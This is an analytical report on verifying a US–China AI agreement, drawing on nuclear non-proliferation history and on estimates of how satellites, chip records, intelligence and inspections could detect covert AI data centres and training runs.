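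Analysts kept watching India because it refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they assumed it would keep its promise to foreign suppliers to use their reactors peacefully. In an October 1969 assessment, British analysts wrote that safeguards on India's first two power stations should make diversion "difficult if not impossible". British analysts also considered that India might evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but cut the passage before sending the paper to allied agencies. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada.

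Here the cover misled professional analysts, whereas in the earlier cases it mostly misled politicians. But the reactor came with a pledge and no inspections, and India had said openly that it did not think a "peaceful" explosion would break its agreements. The analysts had treated a disputed pledge as if it were being verified.

Where inspectors did have access, intelligence agencies used what they learned. After the explosion, British intelligence followed safeguards reports on individual Indian plants. American analysts studied the IAEA's controls at an Argentine reactor and gave the IAEA leads in return. Without a right of access, agencies could fail to confirm even a good lead. Argentina was secretly building an enrichment plant, and a former Argentine official said that when satellite pictures led an American embassy officer to ask for a visit, his hosts camouflaged the site and gave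 him a false tour. IAEA officials were the first foreigners to see inside after Argentina announced the plant in 1983.

Bollfrass also found that analysts usually described a country's existing facilities correctly but struggled to predict what its leaders would do with them. More intelligence about intentions did not reliably help.

### Whether joining holds states back

An agreement can also make cheating less likely, which lowers the prior in the worked example. Studies of this effect face selection bias, because the states that join a treaty differ from those that stay out, and that difference may explain what they do afterwards.

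Suppose 20 of 100 states want nuclear weapons, and half of those 20 will pursue them whether or not they join a treaty. Of the 80 uninterested states, 70 join, but only four of the 20 interested ones do. Two of the 74 members then pursue weapons, or 3%, compared with eight of the 26 non-members, or 31%. The treaty appears to have cut the risk by nine tenths, even though it had no effect. A researcher who knew which states were interested would see this, since half of the interested states pursue weapons among both members and non-members.

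Nobody can observe a government's secret wishes, so in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated each state's attitude to commitments of this kind from its record of joining treaties. They then compared members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members of similar attitude and found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it assumes that a state's treaty record reveals its interest in the bomb. A government that wants a bomb might sign most treaties and stay out of this one. Undiscovered programmes also bias these studies, as they do the historical cases. If members hide their programmes better than non-members do, the treaty will look more effective than it is.

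The comparison group has also nearly disappeared. More than 190 countries have signed the treaty, and India, Israel and Pakistan, the best-known states that never did, all have nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that 13 quantitative studies reached varying results and asks whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect. Its companion piece, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, gives the optimists' simplest evidence, that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is true and fairly impressive, but North Korea got most of the way to a weapon before it left the treaty.

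Optimists say the treaty works partly by making states less uncertain about one another. Studies of weapons pursuit cannot confirm this, because pursuit could fall for reasons unrelated to information, such as fear of sanctions. Suppose one treaty halves the number of states that start weapons programmes but leaves the chance of discovering each programme at 40%. Another changes nobody's behaviour but raises that chance to 80%. A study of pursuit would find a large effect for the first treaty and none for the second, though only the second made programmes easier to detect.

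### Whether membership helps a weapons programme

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested whether membership makes states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Using records since 1972 of the civilian nuclear projects that the IAEA helps its members with, they found that pursuit was more likely among states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which is the making and processing of reactor fuel.

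Selection bias runs the other way here, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, and its request may be a result of that ambition. Either way, such a request would be a useful clue for an analyst. Brown and Kaplow's finding does not show that IAEA membership hid anything, because they studied whether states start a programme, and the cover objection is about whether outsiders notice one.

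Other researchers doubt that civilian help matters much. Hymans (2011), writing before Brown and Kaplow, argued that international cooperation can hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that outsiders have feared since the start of the nuclear age that energy programmes would lead to weapons, and that by acting on this fear they partly prevented it. A state with reactors gets more scrutiny and has more to lose from sanctions. If that is right, a declared civilian industry can make a secret military one easier to find rather than hide it. This effect depends on outsiders staying suspicious, and the analysts who trusted India's promises did not.

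### Whether states share what they know

Intelligence helps inspectors only if governments hand it over. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argued that states often want to reveal another state's violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources. An international body that can keep secrets may solve this by acting on the information without publishing it.

To test the idea, Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, governments shared more intelligence with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is the most direct statistical evidence that an agreement's institutions can put national intelligence to better use. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to interpret, because the data include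 only those that somebody has discovered. States may have been deterred or may have hidden their facilities better, though more sharing makes better hiding a less likely explanation. The IAEA's reforms also came after the Cold War had ended, when much else had changed.

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers shared intelligence critical to verification but warns that sharing it creates risks for both the agencies that provide it and the inspectors who receive it. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq is an extreme example of the risk to inspectors.

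Secrecy also distorts the record that all these studies use. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a treaty, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened. Governments that understand this publicise only some violations. Public lists may therefore leave out cases that intelligence agencies know about, as well as cases that nobody has found, and a researcher cannot tell from the list how many of either there are.

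### Applying the results to two parties and AI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly commits states without nuclear weapons to not acquiring them, and much of its force comes from pressure by stronger states. A US–China agreement on AI would bind two leading developers, and no stronger state could pressure either of them. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is also an average over many governments, a good number of which barely wanted a bomb, so it provides very little evidence about how much a promise would restrain a government that badly wants to win.

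Joining a two-party agreement would also reveal less. When almost 200 governments can sign or refuse, a refusal draws attention to a state, but two governments that have negotiated a text together will both sign it. Each can still learn from the clauses the other resists. Analysts drew useful conclusions from the safeguards India would not accept, and a government that agreed to report its training runs but opposed every form of site visit would raise similar questions.

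Carnegie and Carson's result carries over only if the parties create a third body. In a purely bilateral agreement, a government has to raise its suspicions with the suspect, the party it least wants to tell about its sources. Bilateral agreements do have an advantage in access. Wan and colleagues attributed the high scores of the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties to the two sides' equal incentive and ability to demand rigorous verification. They expect oversight of leading AI models to remain more selective and less intrusive.

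Brown and Kaplow's worry applies if an AI agreement rewards its members in kind, for instance with access to advanced chips in return for accepting limits. A cheater would want the chips more than anyone, and they would help its hidden project as well as its declared ones.

Miller's percentages do not transfer to AI, because the analysts he studied were asking whether a state wanted a weapon at all, and nobody doubts that the United States and China want better AI. The pattern in his data may be more useful. Agencies new to a subject may be more likely to suspect everybody, as American analysts did in 1957, than to miss cheating. If so, information that clears an honest party would be very useful. At the late-1950s rates, an alarm would raise a 20% suspicion only to 21%. Halving the false-alarm rate from 72% to 36% would let an alarm raise it to 35%, even if inspectors never caught one extra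 cheater.

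## What intelligence can learn about rival AI programmes without an agreement

No government has published an estimate of how often its agencies would detect a covert AI project or wrongly suspect one, so there is no AI equivalent of Miller's counts of American nuclear predictions. The best substitute is public research based on company reports, official records and commercial satellite images. Intelligence agencies can use the same sources, and can also intercept messages and recruit agents, so this research gives a rough minimum for what a competent agency could know.

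An agency would want to know where a rival's AI chips are, how many there are, who owns them, what they are for and what the work done on them has achieved. No single source covers all of this.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it mostly leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and thermal images | Location and rough capacity of large sites | Who uses a site, and for what |
| Electricity supply | Capacity, and whether a site is running | Purpose and results |
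| Chip sales and customs records | How many chips a company or country has | Where the chips are and what they do |
| Papers and released models | Results, and often methods | Anything a developer keeps back |
| Intercepted communications | Plans, purpose, unpublished results | Whatever staff do not send |
| Recruits and whistleblowers | Plans, purpose, unpublished results | Projects where nobody talks |

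### Data centres from above

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10 to 20%. The two datasets define their subject differently, so the comparison is rough, but outsiders have clearly located much more of the world's AI computing in under two years.

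The 46% is not a detection probability. Most owners of the missing sites are probably not hiding them, and researchers may not have got to them yet. A covert site would be harder to find. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, so the database presumably covers a smaller share of the sites in China.

The researchers usually start with a lead. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike warehouses, large AI data centres have cooling equipment outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

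Cooling equipment also indicates capacity, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A calculation from a figure in a local permit gives almost exactly the same capacity. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but some are much further off. They once mistook another kind of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

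The method also works on a rival's territory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for computing. Its computing capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns in Memphis. The researchers did not need access to the site. They used satellite images, Huawei's own disclosures and what they knew about the supply of Chinese chips.

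Satellite images do not show the chips inside a building. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images also give little indication of how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that chips are not visible but argues that images are useful for making broad estimates and checking companies' claims. It compared announcements with images for a site in the United Arab Emirates and Elon Musk's site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both.

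Thermal images can show whether a site is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published one of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, owned by a bitcoin-mining company, and said it showed activity in the cooling systems and substations. Bitcoin machines and AI chips both turn electricity into heat, so an analyst who did not know the owner might have struggled to tell which kind of hardware was inside.

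### Why small sites disappear

Satellite images become unreliable for detecting data centres below about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 10 MW figure comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer tested on satellite images in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below.

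They attribute the limit to cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers but can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is conspicuous. At 1 MW, a data centre can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

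The true limit could be higher or lower. The estimate comes from a single piece of open research that covered very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the owners in the sample were not hiding their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to hide a data centre might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

A covert Chinese project would be easier to hide with smuggled American chips than with Chinese ones, because the American chips provide more computing power per megawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 gets almost 1,200 H100-equivalents from each megawatt and Huawei's Horinger site gets about 480. A 10 MW building would therefore hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Colossus 2, but fewer than 5,000 with Huawei's.

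Whether a 10 MW blind spot is serious depends on what an agreement prohibits. At a third of their rated speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take less than two days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow in a training run. They would take about 18 days to reach 10²⁵, the limit in another proposal, and almost five years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in two others. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a high limit but would be nearly useless for a low one. A state could also split a run between several small sites, if its engineers could train across slow connections.

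Electricity records have similar limits. An AI data centre uses a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, which distinguishes it from an office block. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories do too, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. The rival's utilities also hold these records, so a foreign agency would have to steal them.

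An analyst searching for a 10 MW site among the world's known data centres would have between 335 and 1,325 candidates, according to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. For a 0.1 MW site, there would be 10,000 to 30,000 candidates, and the analyst would also have to consider ordinary buildings.

### Following the chips

Chips are easier to count than buildings because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced ones, and sellers such as Nvidia report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures divides Nvidia's sales among buyers using Nvidia's disclosures of how much data centre revenue comes from its biggest customers and analysts' estimates of each customer's share. The buyers' own spending reports provide a check.

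Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that, at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten used the same data to count chips. Of 20.2 million, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to a named company, and another 1.1 million to China without naming the buyers. The owners of the remaining 3.4 million or so were smaller companies or unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough but very high upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

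Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presented estimates of how much computing capacity developers use, but they covered only five developers, all American.

Smuggling makes the figures for China much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. Its central estimate puts official Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips since 2022 at only 400,000. Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from customs records and court cases. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In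 2026 American prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker SuperMicro of illegally shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China.

By a rough calculation, Chinese companies officially had about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and between 1.3 and 2.6 million once smuggled chips are included. Google owned about 5 million, around a quarter of the world's total, so an analyst can be confident that Google alone had more computing capacity than all of China. But the gap between the low and high estimates is equivalent to 130 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each about the largest size that satellites might miss. The Chinese total also excludes American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which was legal as of early 2026.

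The Chinese government publishes some figures. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites an official target for national computing capacity in 2025 and a count of 633 large data centres in 2023. Such totals give little idea of what any one developer can use. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, makes its own estimate and expresses hope that the US government is secretly keeping a credible one, evidently without knowing whether it is.

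### What developers publish, write and say

Chinese developers reveal a good deal about their results by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's cooperation. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Papers often add details about training methods and the chips used. But developers choose what to publish, and a covert project would publish nothing.

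Intercepted communications could fill that gap. An engineer's message may mention a military customer or an unexpectedly capable model, neither of which a satellite can photograph. Almost nothing is public about how well agencies intercept such messages. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss signals intelligence only in general terms because a careful project can suppress the signals that such intelligence depends on.

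Human sources could describe a project's purpose, but intelligence officers may not know what to ask them. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that the usual ways of telling CIA officers what to collect are too slow for AI. He served in the CIA until 2014 and was giving his own views in its journal. An officer who heard a contact mention chip-making equipment or a loss-of-control incident, he argues, might not realise it was worth reporting, so he wants every officer to have basic training in AI. He also thinks some people who work on AI could be unusually open to recruitment because they fear what they are building.

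He expects AI to make human sources harder to use as well. Cameras and facial recognition can help a security service reconstruct an intelligence officer's movements, and a dishonest agent can use a language model to invent convincing reports. People may be the best source on what a hidden project is for, even as they become harder to meet and to believe. Whistleblowers don't have to meet a foreign spy, but a small covert site would employ few people who could talk.

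### The DeepSeek surprise

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It performed close to the best American models on several tests, and DeepSeek appeared to have built it for much less money. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many Americans had thought China was further behind. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said the United States was probably two or three years ahead.

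The government seems to have been surprised too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report from The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research. This inference may be unfair to the agencies, since officials could have ignored a classified warning, but no such warning has been made public.

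The warning signs were public. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model it built R1 on, with a paper reporting that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the surrounding equipment, the cluster would have needed about 3 MW. A standalone cluster of that size would have been well below what satellites reliably find, but anyone could read the paper. The failure was mainly inattention, the opposite of the blanket suspicion that Miller found among American analysts in the late 1950s.

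Later assessments of DeepSeek's models fared better than assessments of its resources. In June 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. That September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published tests in which DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones. Epoch AI's later cybersecurity comparison found a gap of six or seven months, close to Sacks's guess. These estimates were possible because the models were available to test.

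Which chips DeepSeek has, and how it got them, is still disputed. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior American official as saying that the company had tried to use shell companies to evade export controls and had access to large numbers of H100 chips. Nvidia replied that, as far as it knew, DeepSeek had used lawfully bought H800s. A leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since provided more details. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses other public evidence to examine the transcript's most important technical claims, including what DeepSeek could do with its reported chips.

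Official statements have been much less specific. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House called for the government to prioritise collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Neither document included an estimate of the chance of discovering a hidden project.

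### Deterrence by sabotage

One prominent proposal depends heavily on what countries can learn without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, could dominate all others. Countries would therefore watch their rivals' progress and sabotage any project that came too close, starting with cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to missile strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to dominate.

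According to the paper, this situation would arise naturally but would need maintenance. Its recommendations, as summarised by AI Frontiers, include improving communication between rivals, building data centres away from cities and developing ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

That distinction matters because false alarms would be dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that the other side's agencies would detect 60% of bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, they would raise 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong 76% of the time. Perfect detection would still leave it wrong 66% of the time. Keeping detection at 60% but cutting false alarms to 2% would reduce this to 39%. A government relying on sabotage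 therefore has most to gain from information that shows which projects are not bids for dominance. To get it, the government has to know what a data centre is being used for, which satellites and chip records are least able to show.

AI Frontiers raises other problems with observing a rival's progress. Chips and data centres may be poor guides because better algorithms can substitute for them, as DeepSeek's success suggested. A breakthrough could come too quickly for the other side to confirm it and respond. Many companies work on AI at many sites, so there are more places to watch. Spying could also cause the escalation it is meant to prevent, since an agent inside a laboratory to monitor it can also steal its methods. And a state that fears sabotage has a reason to use disinformation to understate its progress.

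DeepSeek's R1 caught analysts unprepared, but it only came close, at lower cost, to a level that American developers had already reached. It does not prove that a small project could get far ahead of everyone else. If superintelligence needs the largest clusters, a government would be surprised only if it missed a cluster much larger than DeepSeek's.

### How much is already visible

A more optimistic view is that rivals can already see what matters most. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Colossus 2 has now reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A site small enough to escape satellites would have about 1% of that capacity. Many of the biggest sites take more than a year to build, so a rival has warning of new capacity long before anyone can use it. Rivals can also learn from open-weight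 models what Chinese developers achieved with the chips they had.

This argument is strong for large projects that compete by using more computing power than anyone else. It is weaker if a developer makes a breakthrough inside a known data centre, because satellites would show no change and the rival would depend on intercepts, agents or the developer's own announcements. In that case, an agreement that let monitors check what ran on declared chips might be more useful than one that only listed buildings.

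What can be learned about a site also depends on whether someone collects and analyses the available evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) noted that the actual capacity of the largest data centres had until then been unclear, even though many were in the United States and had filed public permits.

China can probably learn more about American AI than the United States can learn about Chinese AI. American local governments publish building and air quality permits, which often reveal how much backup power a data centre will have, and American companies disclose their spending to investors. AI Frontiers describes security at Western laboratories as "shockingly lax" and Chinese laboratories as probably much harder to infiltrate. The United States has the advantage that it can download China's leading models, but Chinese companies could stop releasing them. If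 China does already know more, Washington would learn more than Beijing from mutual declarations, and Beijing might ask for something else in return.

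## What declarations and inspections could add for AI

National intelligence is weak at finding small data centres and at learning what a rival does inside large ones. Nobody has measured how much an agreement would help with either, because no AI agreement with monitoring exists. The available estimates are judgements by researchers, most of whom want some kind of agreement.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use some of them, such as satellites, on its own. Others need the suspected state's permission, or rules about the chips themselves. Only these would be unavailable without an agreement, although a ban on concealment could make satellites more useful too.

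### Finding hidden sites

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten rated how well three physical methods would find data centres of four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. They rated each method separately for sites that nobody is hiding and sites whose owners are actively concealing them.

| | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites, which need no cooperation | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
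| Aircraft, which need access to airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records, which need the utility's help | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Any of the three, if the owner conceals the site | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Cooperation adds very little by these ratings. Overflights help only with openly run sites of about 1,000 H100-equivalents, where they can clarify some of what satellite images leave unclear. The ratings for concealed sites are the same with or without access.

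The ratings are rough. Koopmanschap and Barten based them mostly on the cooling equipment and electricity that a site of each size would need. Only the satellite ratings are backed by a test, the small one described in the last section. "Partly works" could mean a 20% or a 70% chance of detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that the effect of concealment is very uncertain.

They also rated the methods one at a time, although they expect independent methods to work better together. In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings and 20 visits, suppose analysts use aerial pictures to rule out 80% of the innocent buildings, with a one-in-five chance of also ruling out the building that holds the covert project. About 200 buildings remain, and 20 visits have an 8% chance of finding the project. If electricity records are just as good a filter and their errors are independent, about 40 buildings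 remain and the chance rises to 32%. So a method that seldom finds anything by itself could still quadruple inspectors' chance of finding the project. The errors may not be independent, though, since a site designed to look ordinary from the air may also have been designed to look ordinary in its electricity records.

How much declarations and inspections would add depends on what intelligence agencies can already learn without them. Wasil and colleagues say a state can do energy monitoring alone, while Koopmanschap and Barten think it needs the utility's cooperation. If American agencies can already obtain Chinese electricity records secretly, an agreement to share those records adds less.

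Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about sales records, building permits, researchers' employment and informants. They rate these as partly useful even for the smallest openly run sites, where all three physical methods fail. Records and human sources are most of the remaining evidence at that size, and an agreement could provide more of both.

### How large a covert project could be

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, made a more detailed estimate for *AI 2040: Plan A*, its recommendation for what the American and Chinese governments should do. Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence calls it an arms control deal at the most basic level. The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that both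 sides audit.

The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that the effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a central estimate of about 1.5 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

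In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the monitored projects share about 100 million for research, or 200 times as many. The scenario assumes that computing capacity largely determines the speed of progress, so the covert project is expected to fall far behind. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the scenario's calculations, a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

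A slow project also gives monitors longer to find it. If they had a 10% chance of detecting it each year, they would have a 19% chance of detecting it within two years and a 65% chance within ten. These figures assume that each year's chance is independent of the others, which overstates the monitors' odds. Still, even weak monitoring might meet Nitze's standard if limits on chips slow the cheater enough.

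The authors are less definite about when somebody would find the project. Their estimate of hidden chips leaves out the chance of discovery after the project begins. In replies to critics, they said that someone would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but that they are less sure of this than of their other claims. They expect better lie detectors and new ways of checking AI work to settle the question by 2040, though neither technology is available yet in the form this would require.

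The estimates rest on several assumptions:

- The United States carries out the policies competently.
- China starts diverting chips only a year ahead, when a government that expected a deal might start earlier.
- The agreement begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. If it began later, the covert project would start with much better AI to help it, and the authors say they would worry much more.
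- Few new algorithms leak to the covert project.

Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they list the subject among those that most need further work.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips are already outside American view. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's total. That is roughly 3% of the world's capacity at the time, or more than twice the upper end of the plan's range. The comparison is loose, because many smuggled chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work rather than hidden in a single project. But it suggests the plan assumes that declarations and audits would shrink the unexplained share considerably.

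The agreement might not last as long as the covert project needs. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that *AI 2040* itself gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. Its individual authors put the chance of anything like the plan happening at only 3% to 15%. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. The estimate of hidden chips has the same weakness, because it shows what a determined government could achieve and is little guide to what a distracted one would do.

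If the deal did collapse, both countries would have huge numbers of declared chips ready for unrestricted work. The AI researcher Tom Davidson has called these chips "dry tinder". An agreement that kept the world's total low would avoid this, but would make each hidden chip more important. A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have 0.25% of the world's capacity if the total were 200 million, and 2.5% if it were 20 million. If most of the world's chips had been dismantled, it might be the largest project anywhere.

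### Records, declarations and checks on the work

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, and one by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Seven would have on-site inspectors, seven would keep a register of where chips are, and five would protect whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the proposals concentrate on stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules and pay less attention to finding unmonitored ones.

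Production records would add the most certainty about the future. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and that governments could halt production if the tracking failed. American officials already know a lot about chips made by TSMC but less about chips made in China, so auditors in Chinese factories would add more to their knowledge.

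Tracking new chips also makes old hidden chips matter less. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents all stayed hidden and no more were added, they would fall from about 3% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 to 0.3% in the scenario's 2029. They would also wear out, and if 15% failed each year without replacement, fewer than 130,000 would be left after ten years. This reasoning suits Plan A, where the concern is how far a cheater lags behind. It does not help with an agreement that treats a fixed number of chips as dangerous, since the smuggled chips would exceed that number for years.

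Site declarations would give each government a formal claim to compare with its own estimates. By the rough calculation in the last section, China had between 1.3 million and 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A declaration of one million would fall below that range, so American officials could ask about the difference. A declaration of 1.5 million would look plausible but could omit more than a million. Declarations are best at exposing large omissions, and they become more useful as intelligence improves.

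Inspectors could then compare the chips in a building with the factory's records. If a chip shipped to a declared site was not there, that would be evidence of diversion, even if nobody knew where it had gone. This check needs both records and visits, because records alone might be false and a visit alone would not show which chips were missing. Six of the eight proposals also include challenge inspections, which would let a government follow up a satellite picture of an undeclared site. If the building were a cryptocurrency mine, one visit would show that, while years of satellite pictures might not.

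Inspectors would still have to learn what the chips were doing. One way is to account for all the chips' working time. At a third of its rated speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents does about 2 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If inspectors could not explain 1% of these, 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be unaccounted for, which is 20 times the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in a training run. A 1% gap that would satisfy a financial auditor could therefore be far too large for a strict agreement.

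Monitors could also check a declaration by repeating part of the declared work. A developer would hand over a record of a training run, divided into segments, with a digital fingerprint of the model at the end of each. Monitors would choose some segments at random, repeat them inside the data centre and see whether the fingerprints matched. If a run had 100,000 segments and the developer had misreported 1% of them, repeating 300 would give monitors a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment and would take 0.3% more computing.

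Honest developers could also fail this test, because chips do not always produce identical results from the same calculation. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed to match, an honest site would have a 26% chance of at least one failure among the 300. Monitors would need to allow some tolerance or repeat the failed segments before accusing anyone. Repeating them would clear nearly all honest sites if the failures were random, but the segments would fail again if the cause was a faulty batch of chips.

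The Oxford report makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It proposes combining inspectors, cameras, checks built into chips, separate monitoring devices and challenge inspections, so that a cheater would have to defeat several of them at once.

Whistleblowers could report a covert site that no instrument had found, and a report is more likely at a site with more staff. If each employee had a 1% chance of reporting the site in a year, the chance of exposure within that year would be 63% with 100 staff and 18% with 20. Wasil and colleagues include whistleblowers among the methods that a state can use alone, since it can offer money or asylum without a treaty. An agreement would add a public rule that the employer was breaking and perhaps a right to interview staff. Domestic legal protection for whistleblowers is less useful when the government runs the secret project.

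Few of these measures have faced a government that was trying to defeat them.

| Measure | What it could add | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip production records | Numbers and destinations of new chips | Company and export records, but no joint tracking |
| Site declarations | A claim to compare with intelligence | Long practice in nuclear treaties, none for AI |
| On-site inspections | Chip counts and a look inside suspect buildings | Long practice in nuclear treaties, none for AI |
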